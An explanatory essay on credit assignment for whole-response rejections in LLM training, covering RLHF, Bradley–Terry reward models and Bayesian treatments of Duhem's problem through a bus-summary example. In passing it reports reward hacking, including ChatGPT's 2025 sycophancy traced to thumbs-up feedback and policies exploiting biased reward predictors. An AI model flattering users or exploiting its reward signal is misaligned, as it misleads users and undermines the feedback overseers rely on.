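# Credit assignment when a human rejects a whole model response

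## What a rejection tells a model and what it leaves open

Companies that build assistants on large language models train them partly on human judgments of their responses. Training makes the kinds of responses people approve of more likely and the kinds they disapprove of less likely. Many negative judgments apply to a whole response and come without a reason. A *rejection* is a judgment of this kind, either a thumbs-down on a response or the choice of another response in its place. A response has many parts and properties, and a rejection doesn't identify which of them led to it. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. The term goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who asked in 1961 how a program that wins or loses a game of chess could divide the credit among the many decisions it made.

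Suppose a user pastes in a long report on a town's bus service and asks for a short summary. The assistant's answer opens by complimenting the user on a fascinating choice of document. It gives the main findings correctly, except that it dates the council's approval of the new timetable to March 2021 instead of March 2022. The answer is 350 words long and ends with a correct caveat that the passenger figures leave out school buses. The user clicks thumbs-down and leaves.

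### How the response came about

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, define a language model as exactly this rule for choosing the next token, which is why the field also calls it a *policy*. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

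$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

After writing "the council approved the new timetable in March", the assistant might have given the correct year, "2022", a probability of 0.7 and "2021" a probability of 0.2 (treating a year as one token). It would then write "2021" one time in five, and the rest of the response would build on that error. If asked again, the same model might well get the date right.

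### How people pass judgment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the two usual ways of collecting verdicts. An application can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, or it can show two responses to the same prompt and have the user pick the better one. The second method yields a *preference pair*, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected. Some interfaces let people rate how much better the chosen response is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training.

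Neither kind of verdict includes a reason. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) distinguishes feedback that explains how to fix a response, feedback that only points out the problem, and feedback that only calls the response wrong. For the bus summary, these would be "it was 2022, not 2021", "you have the date wrong" and "that's wrong". A bare thumbs-down gives no more information than "that's wrong", and arguably less, since a user can dislike a response without thinking it wrong. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, treats a thumbs-down as a sign of a "poor quality, inaccurate, or unhelpful response", which covers several different complaints.

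Some products also ask for the reason behind a rejection. The chatbot in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) followed each thumbs-down with a menu of reasons, including "Off Topic / Ignoring Me" and "Nonsensical / Incorrect". The choice narrows down what went wrong, but "Nonsensical / Incorrect" would cover both a wrong year and a page of gibberish. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the feedback tools of 32 products and notes that yes-or-no votes hide which aspect of an output prompted the vote, and that finer-grained options may not fully solve this.

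### How verdicts train the model

The classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three steps. As Lambert recounts it, developers first train a model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests at all. They then collect preference pairs (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and use them to train a *reward model*, a second language model altered to take a prompt and a response and return a single score. In the last step, the first model writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

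The link between a human choice and a score is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one summary scores 3 and another scores 1, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is about 0.88. Scores of 53 and 51 would give the same 0.88, because only the difference counts. Training lowers the average of the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Here the loss is 0.13 if the person prefers the higher-scoring summary and 2.13 if they prefer the other, so surprising choices change the reward model the most.

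Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A lone thumbs-down has no paired response to compare with, so it needs a different method. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict user reactions, including a thumbs-down, from the conversation and the response. They ended up using only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation. They used these only to help select good responses for further training, because a policy optimized directly against such predictions could exploit their biases. In a related case recounted by Frik and colleagues, OpenAI traced the excessive flattery of a 2025 version of ChatGPT partly to an added reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

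By 2026, training recipes had many more stages, and programs can often check answers in mathematics and code. Human preferences still matter most for tone, style and other qualities that are hard to specify. In the standard setup, the entire response gets one reward, even if it is hundreds of tokens long, and the training algorithm has to turn that number into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

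### What the user may have disliked

The possible faults in the bus summary differ in type as well as location. The problem might be a single token, a *span* (a continuous stretch of text), or an *attribute* (a property of the whole response, such as length or tone), and the model would learn something different in each case.

| Candidate | In the bus summary | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| A token | The year "2021" | Check dates |
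| A span | The opening compliment | Skip the flattery |
| Another span | The note about school buses | Drop caveats |
| An attribute | 350 words for a "short" summary | Be brief |
| A combination | A caveat on top of an already long text | Add caveats only where there is room |
| A misread request | The user wanted the recommendations, not the findings | Find out what the summary is for |
| A careless click | The user aimed for thumbs-up and missed | Change nothing |

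Learning to check dates would improve almost any later summary, but learning to drop caveats would make many of them worse, since the caveat was true and somebody planning school transport would need it. The caveat may still be why the summary was rejected, because people do reject responses that have nothing wrong with them. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from logged conversations, found that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request.

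"Be brief" is a safer lesson for this user, who asked for something short, than for users in general. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that some people prefer detailed explanations and others short answers. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 categorized signs of dissatisfaction in real conversations, and 5.5% of those signs concerned too little detail. A model that had learned brevity from the bus summary would presumably annoy those users more.

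Combinations of causes are harder to deal with than the table suggests. The wrong year and the length may each have been enough on its own to cause the thumbs-down. If so, fixing only one would still have left a rejected summary, and a test that changes one thing at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Even if the only possible causes are the compliment, the year, the length and the caveat, there are 15 possible sets of one or more causes. The physicist Pierre Duhem described a similar problem with failed experiments, which count against a group of assumptions without showing which one is false.

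Other causes of rejection are not visible in the text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, although the recipe met the request as written. A user may also be reacting to an earlier answer, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* assumes that feedback always concerns the latest one. Some users may also click carelessly. Crowdworkers who reviewed verdicts in *BlenderBot 3* disagreed with 21% of users' dislikes, but that figure is at best a rough guide to carelessness, since a crowdworker may want different things from a conversation than the user did.

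A comparison with a second response may not show which feature the user objected to. Suppose the user preferred a rival summary with no compliment, the right year, 100 words and no caveat. A reward model that subtracts points for each of the rejected summary's four features could score the rival 2 points higher by subtracting 2 points for the wrong year only, 2 points for the caveat only, or half a point for each feature. All three versions predict the user's choice with probability 0.88, so they have the same loss. But they make different predictions about two short, accurate, unflattering summaries that differ only in that one has a caveat. The predicted chance that a person prefers the one with the caveat is 50% if the model penalizes only the year, 38% if it penalizes all four features equally, and 12% if it penalizes only the caveat.

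Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a general problem with the Bradley–Terry model as developers use it. Two options usually differ in many ways, and the model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice. People, by contrast, rely heavily on background knowledge when they guess at motives. If a student chose Brown University over Penn State, small classes seem a much likelier reason than alphabetical order. The Bradley–Terry formula contains no such knowledge, so whatever favors one explanation over another has to come from elsewhere, such as other verdicts or what the model being trained already learned from text.

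### Which part, and which rule

The question "what was wrong with it" combines two questions. The first is which part of the rejected response was at fault. The second is which general rule that part broke, since the same rule would apply to future responses.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the credit or blame that one unit of a response, such as a token or a segment, deserves. It is the difference in average outcome between keeping the unit and replacing it with a stated alternative, when everything before it stays the same and the rest unfolds under the same conditions. The result depends on the alternative. The year "2021" looks bad compared with "2022", probably looks no worse than "2019", and could look better or worse than a sentence with no date.

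A model that knows which part of its response the user objected to still has to work out what rule to learn. If the user objected only to the year, the model could learn that this council approved this timetable in 2022, that it should check every date against the source, that it should check every figure, or that short summaries should leave dates out. Any of these would have prevented the mistake, but they would have different effects on the next report. That report might misquote a cost, which only the rule about checking figures would catch. The rule about leaving dates out would remove correct and useful information.

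Knowing the rule behind a rejection also doesn't always identify which part of the response caused it. If the user wanted brevity, the summary was 250 words too long, but no particular 250 words were to blame. An editor could satisfy the user by cutting the compliment and the caveat, or by trimming every sentence.

A rule may also apply only to some users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether pieces of negative feedback from real conversations contained something to act on for every future user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% of them did, and a person who checked 165 of its judgments marked 86.1% as correct. The vegan complaint doesn't meet that standard, because it is worth remembering for that user but is a poor reason to leave cheese out of pasta for everyone. The users in the study had put their dissatisfaction into words, unlike the reader of the bus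 summary.

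## What philosophers of science say about blame after a failed test

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, who also wrote about the history and philosophy of physics, raised the problem of blame after a failed experiment. He published his argument in the early twentieth century, and philosophers still disagree about how much follows from it. Much of their debate also applies to the thumbs-down on the bus summary.

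### Duhem's argument

Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* illustrates the point with a dispute about light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, while Huygens, Young and Fresnel held that it consists of waves in a medium. On the projectile theory, light bends as it enters water because the water speeds it up, so it should travel faster in water than in air. The wave theory predicts that it travels more slowly. François Arago suggested a way to compare the two speeds, and Léon Foucault carried out the experiment in 1850 with a rotating mirror. His apparatus produced two spots of light, one colorless and one greenish. The greenish spot would appear on the left if light was faster in water and on the right if it was faster in air. It appeared on the right, and Arago concluded that the projectile theory was false.

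Duhem thought this was too quick. "Light consists of projectiles" implies nothing by itself about the speed of light in water. To get a prediction, a physicist has to add assumptions about the forces that air and water exert on the projectiles. Philosophers call such background assumptions *auxiliary hypotheses*. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic in symbols. If $H$ is the hypothesis under test, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the auxiliary hypotheses and $O$ is the predicted observation, the argument runs:

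$$\frac{(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O \qquad\quad \neg O}{\neg\,(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)}$$

The two premises above the line are that the whole group together implies $O$ and that $O$ did not happen. The conclusion below the line is only that at least one member of the group is false. This could be the hypothesis, one of the auxiliaries, or several members at once, so one hypothesis and four auxiliaries allow 31 possible combinations of false members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this inability to tell which members are false *holist underdetermination*. Duhem believed that physicists who cared enough about the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles could have built a theory of optics around it that agreed with Foucault's result.

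The group also includes assumptions about the instrument. Foucault directly observed a greenish spot to the right of a whitish one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that this observation shows nothing about the speed of light without a theory of the apparatus.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't dissect a patient and has to guess where the illness is from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel to find the broken one.

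He meant this only for physics. He thought a physiologist can test a hypothesis more directly, for example by cutting a nerve root to see whether part of the body loses movement but keeps feeling. Most later philosophers apply the argument to every science, because even a test of what a gene does relies on beliefs about what genes are and how to identify them. Gillies argues that even in physics, some hypotheses seem refutable on their own, such as Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Enough observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute it. So the group of hypotheses that a failed prediction puts in doubt can be large or small, and its size has to be worked out case by case.

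### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. The calculation also relied on auxiliary hypotheses, including that only gravity acts on the planets and that there were seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each kept Newton's laws, blamed the assumption that there were seven planets, and worked out where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts that Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted.

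Le Verrier later met a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and in 1859 he found that it was moving faster than Newton's theory predicted. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives his figure for the excess as 38 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He again blamed the number of planets and proposed one inside Mercury's orbit, which he named Vulcan. Astronomers never found it, though Le Verrier still believed in it when he died in 1877. This time Newton's theory was at fault. Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced it in 1915 and implied an excess of 42.89 arcseconds per century. According to Gillies, the best measurement at the end of the nineteenth century was 41.24, plus or minus 2.09.

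The two anomalies looked alike, and the same astronomer explained each by proposing a new planet, once rightly and once wrongly. He could not have distinguished the cases from the failed predictions alone. The evidence that did so came later, when people pointed telescopes at the places where the planets should have been. The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this into a standard for judging repairs to a theory. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) summarizes his distinction between auxiliary hypotheses that develop a theory further and ad hoc ones that only protect its core from the data. By this standard, an extra planet is an acceptable repair because observers can look for it and find that it isn't there.

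### Quine's extension to all belief

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to everything a person believes, from geography to mathematics and logic. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) pictures these beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, the person has to change something but has a wide choice of what to change. In Quine's words, "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that the person is willing to give up enough of their other beliefs. Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, walks down it and sees none. They could give up the belief, or they could decide that they are on a different street, that they were wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine even allowed for changes to the laws of logic.

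Quine didn't think people choose at random which beliefs to revise. They prefer simple systems and changes that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. But he considered these preferences practical, and part of the same system of beliefs as everything else. By 1990 he had narrowed the unit of testing to a cluster of claims just large enough to imply something observable.

*The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) splits what philosophers often call the "Duhem–Quine thesis" into two claims. The first is that a failed test can't refute a single statement on its own. The second is that anyone who wants to keep a given statement can always do so by adjusting others. Duhem argued for a version of the first claim, limited to physics, but didn't make the second. The best-known objections are to the second claim, so they don't affect most of Duhem's argument.

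### Which assumption failed, and which rule is right

Holist underdetermination begins with a set of beliefs and a result that conflicts with them. In *contrastive underdetermination*, the same evidence supports two or more rival rules that disagree about new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a shopping bill. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and the total doesn't show which.

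Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955, is the most famous example. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the rule that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and are blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so the same observations fit the rule that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that the first emerald examined after that date will be blue. Goodman argued that "grue" looks like a cheat because words like "green" are *entrenched* in our language, which is a fact about how we have described things in the past, not about emeralds.

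Duhem also saw the contrastive problem. Even if Foucault had conclusively refuted the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles, he wouldn't have proved that light is a wave in a mechanical medium, because nobody could be sure those were the only two options. James Clerk Maxwell supplied a third when he described light as an electrical disturbance.

Solving one problem leaves the other open. If astronomers had known that Newton's law of gravity was to blame for Mercury's motion, they would still have needed a new law, and many possible laws would have fitted the recorded orbits. For the bus summary, the holist problem is to find the faulty part, and the contrastive problem is to find the rule it broke. Even if we know that the wrong year caused the rejection, the rejection is still consistent with the rule "check dates in reports about buses and guess them in reports about trains", which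 a person would dismiss at once.

### Replies to Quine

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, objected in 1960 that logic doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis can be rescued. Suppose $H$ and the auxiliaries $A$ predicted $O$, but the experiment produced $O'$. To keep $H$ as an explanation of the result, a scientist needs new auxiliaries $A'$ that together with $H$ imply $O'$. This is easy if trivial auxiliaries count, since $A'$ could include $O'$ itself. Nontrivial ones may not exist in a given case, and if they do, somebody has to find them. Ariew reports that Quine accepted this in a letter to Grünbaum, calling the thesis as he had used it "probably trivial". Grünbaum also argued that tests of physical geometry provide an actual counterexample to the thesis. *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses* (1990) concludes that this counterexample doesn't work, but Grünbaum's more modest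 point about the lack of a guarantee doesn't depend on it.

In some settings, a theory can always be rescued from a failed test. Surprisal theory, in the psychology of language, holds that people take longer to read a word the less they expected it. Researchers test the theory by using a language model to measure expectation. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that some suitable language model always exists, so the theory can accommodate any reading times unless there are independent grounds for choosing one model over another. Similarly, a developer can hold on to any belief about good summaries by treating each thumbs-down that conflicts with it as a careless click.

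In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), Larry Laudan replies that Quine's phrase "can be held true" is ambiguous. It can mean that people are able to keep a belief or that it is rational to keep it. People can certainly be foolish enough to hold on to a belief against overwhelming evidence. But Quine's claim would threaten scientific method only if holding on were always rational, and Laudan finds no argument for that in Quine's work.

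He also shows that the surest way to reconcile a theory with a bad result, deleting the auxiliary assumption that connected them, usually weakens the theory. Without that assumption, the theory explains less, predicts less and loses much of the evidence that once supported it. The developer who blames careless clicks has the same problem. If users click too carelessly for their rejections to count as evidence, their thumbs-ups don't count either, and the developer has lost the evidence that anybody liked the summaries.

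Laudan separates two further claims. The first is that any well-supported theory has at least one rival with equal support, which he regards as an open question. The second is that *all* its rivals have equal support, so that a flat earth would be as reasonable as a round one. Only this extravagant second claim would make rules of evidence useless. In the bus summary example, the year and the length could be equally plausible reasons for the rejection even if the user's dislike of the word "timetable" were a less plausible one.

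The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Quine on one point. The principles of good reasoning that Laudan relies on are part of the fabric of belief, so Quine would say that they too are open to revision and that Laudan can't take them for granted. This is a fair defense of Quine's picture of knowledge as a whole, but it matters much less to someone interpreting a thumbs-down, who isn't trying to revise the principles of reasoning.

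Laudan opens his essay with Duhem's line that "pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments." Duhem held that physicists choose between logically permissible repairs by *good sense*, a trained judgment that doesn't reduce to rules. One physicist may keep adding corrections to a theory while another replaces its foundations. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding one hypothesis after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic didn't require him to give it up, but Duhem thought holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

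Good sense describes fairly well how such disputes end, but it offers little help while they are going on. Duhem admitted that it doesn't become clear to everyone at the same time and that vanity clouds it. His own record supports this. His philosophy left plenty of room for replacing Newton's mechanics, but Gillies recounts that in 1915 he violently rejected Einstein's theory of relativity as a product of the German mind. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward model no equivalent of good sense, not even an unreliable one.

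In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that claims of inevitable underdetermination rest on a crude view of evidence, in which evidence equally supports every theory that implies it. On that view, a theory that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils, would have as much support as ordinary geology, even though nothing in the fossils points to that date in particular. Most developed accounts of induction allow evidence to support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences.

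Evidence can also bear on one hypothesis in a set more than on the others. When astronomers find the spectral lines of helium in sunlight, they rely on the optics of cameras and spectrographs, but the lines are strong evidence that the sun contains helium and almost no evidence about the cameras. Randomized trials go further by making the treatment the only systematic difference between two groups, so that a difference in outcome has one likely explanation. In the bus example, if two summaries differed only in the caveat and a person rejected just one, the caveat would be the likely reason.

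Norton objects to the confident claim that evidence never singles out one theory. He doesn't conclude that it always does, and most accounts of induction leave that question open. Probability theory makes precise the idea that evidence can support some theories more than others, and it can divide blame for a failed test among assumptions according to how doubtful each one was beforehand.

Working scientists have ways to narrow down what to blame for a failed test. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how particle physicists use the same auxiliary hypotheses for both theories they compare. They also test each auxiliary separately under several conditions, and they had tested some extensively before the Large Hadron Collider was built. When a prediction then fails, they mainly suspect the part they have not already checked.

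### The group behind a thumbs-down

The bus summary fits Duhem's schema if the prediction is "the user will not reject this summary". That prediction follows only from a group of assumptions, which might run as follows:

1. The user will notice no factual error that matters to them.
2. The user will not mind the opening compliment.
3. The user will accept 350 words as short.
4. The user will find the caveat about school buses worth reading.
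5. The user wanted the report's findings and not its recommendations.
6. Nothing else about the summary will put the user off, including the way its parts combine.
7. The user will judge this summary and not an earlier answer, and will click the button they mean to click.

The user clicked thumbs-down, so at least one of the seven assumptions is false. As with Foucault's spots, we can't tell from logic alone which one. Assumption 7 corresponds to the theory of the apparatus, because it connects the user's opinion to the click that the developer sees.

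The wording of the first assumption matters because a user who never noticed the wrong year can't have rejected the summary over it. Comparing the summary with the report reveals the mistake, but not whether the user noticed it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines a related case, in which a human evaluator overlooks a security flaw in code. When people misjudge what they see, their feedback can fit more than one account of what they value. Knowing what the evaluator believed about the code can sometimes make it possible to recover the right account.

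A thumbs-down also gives less information than the irregularities in Uranus's orbit did. Astronomers had measured how far Uranus strayed and in which direction, and Adams and Le Verrier could use those measurements to calculate where the cause must be. A thumbs-down doesn't show how strongly the user objected or to what, so a user who hated the compliment and one who was mildly annoyed by the length would have produced the same click.

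A verdict can be useful even if some assumptions in the group aren't strictly true. Dethier argues in *How to do things with theory* that Duhem was wrong to treat auxiliary hypotheses as premises, which undermine a conclusion if they are false. In Dethier's view, they work more like instruments, which need only be reliable for the job at hand. Early tests of Newton's theory of gravity relied on a false formula for pendulums that ignores how widely the pendulum swings. The tests were still good because the experimenters kept the swings small, which made the error negligible. Similarly, users don't always click the button they mean to. If they usually do, a developer can still learn from many clicks, though the meaning of any single click remains in doubt.

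### Where the comparison weakens

Unlike a planet that is off course, a user who rejected a summary may know exactly why and could be asked. Duhem's comparison with a doctor who can't dissect a patient leaves out that the doctor can ask where it hurts. If the user answered "too long", only one of the seven suspects would remain. Some users will have reacted to a general impression and would have to guess at their own reasons, and others, like this one, will already have left. Still, the underdetermination here is mostly what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls transient, meaning that it comes from the evidence collected so far and might not survive all the evidence that anyone could collect. Asking the user could resolve it, and under some conditions so could collecting enough verdicts on other summaries.

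Acceptable parts can make an unacceptable whole, as when a caveat makes an already long text too long. Duhem's physicist doesn't have this difficulty, because true statements never jointly imply a false one, so a failed prediction always means that at least one individual assumption is false. Adding assumption 6, "the parts combine well", to the group means that a rejection also shows at least one assumption is false. But that assumption is broad, since any two or more features of the summary could be the ones that clash. Even a watchmaker's method of inspecting each piece separately would miss such a fault, because every piece would pass.

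A response rejected in a comparison may have no fault. Suppose the assistant offers two summaries, both short, accurate and free of compliments, and the user picks the one that lists the changes route by route. The user might have accepted the other summary if it had been offered alone. To predict that it would win, the assistant would have needed the further assumption that the rival was no better, and this may be the only assumption that failed. Foucault's experiment also compared two theories, but a wrong prediction about the speed of light would have counted against the projectile theory even if nobody had thought of waves. Laudan's view of science is closer to a preference pair, since he holds that scientists generally choose among the theories they have rather than measure each against a fixed standard. Comparisons do have an advantage that the particle physicists would recognize, which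 is that the same user judges both responses to the same request, so many of the assumptions about the user are common to both.

Finally, a physicist wants to know which assumption was false, whereas a language model mainly needs to write better responses. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that even science need not aim for truth, only for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is correct. Newton's theory of gravity was false, but astronomers still used it to find Neptune. Similarly, a wrong diagnosis might not harm the next bus summary. If the user objected only to the compliment but the model learned to be brief, its summaries might well drop the compliment to save space, which would satisfy this user despite the wrong diagnosis.

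Van Fraassen's critics have pointed out that theories can agree with all the evidence so far and still disagree about what people will observe next. Similarly, the rules "be brief" and "skip the compliment" may give nearly the same result when someone wants a short summary. But when someone asks for a long one, a model that learned only to be brief will either write too little or write at length and include the compliment again.

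## How probability theory divides the blame

Using probability theory to divide the blame for a failed test requires a probability for each assumption before the evidence comes in, called its *prior*. The assumption's probability afterwards is its *posterior*. Philosophers call this approach *Bayesian*, after Thomas Bayes, who worked out an early version of the rule for calculating the posterior from the prior.

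### Two suspects

The bus summary has at least seven suspects, but two are enough to show the method. Let $h$ be the claim that the date is sound and $a$ the claim that the tone is sound. Suppose for now that the user rejects a summary if either part is flawed and accepts it if both are sound. A rejection then shows that $h$ and $a$ are not both true, and nothing else. In only one of the remaining cases is $h$ true, the case of a sound date and a flawed tone. The posterior of $h$ is the probability of that case divided by the probability of all the cases that remain:

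$$P(h \mid \text{not both}) = \frac{P(h \text{ and not } a)}{P(\text{not both})} = \frac{P(h)\,\big(1 - P(a \mid h)\big)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Here $P(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the tone is sound if the date is sound. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens proposed the formula in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) as an answer to Duhem's problem.

Suppose the date is sound in 90% of the assistant's summaries and the tone in 60%, and that the two are independent, so that $P(a \mid h)$ is also 0.6. A hundred summaries would then divide up like this:

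| | Tone sound | Tone flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Date sound | 54 | 36 |
| Date flawed | 6 | 4 |

The user accepts 54 summaries and rejects 46. Among the rejected ones, the date is sound in 36 and the tone in 6. So a single rejection lowers the probability that the date is sound from 0.9 to 36/46, or about 0.78, and the probability that the tone is sound from 0.6 to 6/46, or about 0.13. Most of the blame falls on the tone because it was less likely to be sound to begin with.

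The rejection also means that learning about the date changes the probability that the tone is sound. If someone checks the report and finds that the date was right, the tone must have been flawed. If the date was wrong, that explains the rejection, and the probability that the tone is sound goes back up to 0.6.

Independence means that knowing whether the date is right gives no information about the tone. Without independence, the answer changes somewhat. If every summary with a sound tone also had a sound date, a rejection would prove that the tone was flawed, and the probability that the date is right would fall to 0.75. If the two flaws never occurred together, the probability of being sound would be 0.8 for the date and 0.2 for the tone.

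### A hundred suspects

Now suppose a response has $n$ independent parts, each flawed with probability 0.01, and that users reject a response exactly when some part is flawed. All the parts are sound with probability $0.99^n$, so the chance of a rejection is $1 - 0.99^n$. A flawed part always leads to a rejection, which makes the calculation for any given part short:

$$P(\text{part flawed} \mid \text{rejection}) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99^n}$$

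Strevens's formula gives the same result if $h$ is "this part is sound" and $a$ is "all the other parts are sound".

| Parts | Chance of a rejection | Chance that a given part is flawed, after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.6% |

If a response has two parts, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, a rejection raises that chance to about 50%. If it has a hundred parts, a rejection raises the chance for each part only to 1.6%, which is hardly worth acting on. The increase is smaller because more parts could be at fault, and because the rejection is less surprising when a response with a hundred parts probably had a flaw anyway.

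The assumption of independence matters more here than it did with two suspects. For ten parts, the figure in the last column can range from 10%, if no response ever has two flaws, to 100%, if a single misreading of the report always spoils all ten parts. Independence gives 10.5%, close to the minimum. Errors in real text probably cluster, because a model writes each token based on the ones before it. A summary that gives the wrong year for the council's decision may then miscount how long the new timetable has been running. If errors cluster, the table understates how much a rejection should lower our opinion of each part.

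The other assumption, that users reject exactly the flawed responses, ignores careless clicks. If users also reject 2% of flawless responses by mistake, the figure for two parts falls from 50% to 25%, because careless clicks are then about as common as real flaws, while the figure for a hundred parts barely changes.

### Newton and the tides

Philosophers developed this kind of calculation to explain why scientists react as they do to failed predictions. Jon Dorling published the standard example in 1979. Astronomers had found that the moon was very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists hailed the result as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer fitted the observations. Scientists saw this as only a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and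 gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were too weak to matter.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this lopsided reaction was rational. He gives a typical scientist of the time a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary hypothesis. These are the same priors as for the date and the tone, but the posteriors are very different. Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary hypothesis falls to 0.003.

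The difference comes from how well the alternatives explain the result. If tidal friction was strong, the moon's motion was unsurprising whether or not Newton was right. If tidal friction was negligible and Newton was wrong, some other theory had to explain the motion, and nearly all the serious rivals had as much trouble with it as Newton's did. Dorling estimates that only a fiftieth of the belief a scientist gave to rival theories went to ones that would produce such an effect. In terms of odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), the calculation for Newton's theory is:

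$$\text{new odds} = \frac{\text{old odds}}{1 + \frac{1}{50} \times \text{odds on the auxiliary}} = \frac{9}{1 + \frac{1}{50} \times 1.5} \approx 8.74$$

Odds of 8.74 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.897. Replacing 1/50 with 1 in the same equation gives odds of 3.6 to 1, which correspond to the probability of 0.78 in the bus summary.

The summary example gives a result like the moon example's if users always reject a bad tone but, when the tone is fine, notice and reject a wrong date only one time in fifty. After a rejection, the probability that the date is right is then 0.897, and the probability that the tone is fine is 0.003. A fault that users rarely notice gets almost none of the blame for a rejection and may keep appearing in later summaries.

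Dorling shows that an assumption can take nearly all the blame even if it was the more probable one beforehand. If he swaps the priors, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary hypothesis falls to 0.067. He thinks the theory takes more of the blame in the social sciences, where plausible rivals usually predict the result that contradicted it. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose, which most rival theories could easily account for.

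Dorling admits that his priors are guesses about how scientists would have bet, but he replies that the result holds under large changes to them. Even a scientist who was 99% sure that tidal friction was negligible should have blamed that assumption more than Newton's theory.

### Separating the refutation from the rest

Strevens objects that this standard solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. One might worry about this because the figure of 1/50, which largely determines how the blame is divided, is an opinion about how well one combination of hypotheses explains the result compared with the others. Someone who doubts that a failed test can show which hypothesis is at fault has no reason to accept that figure.

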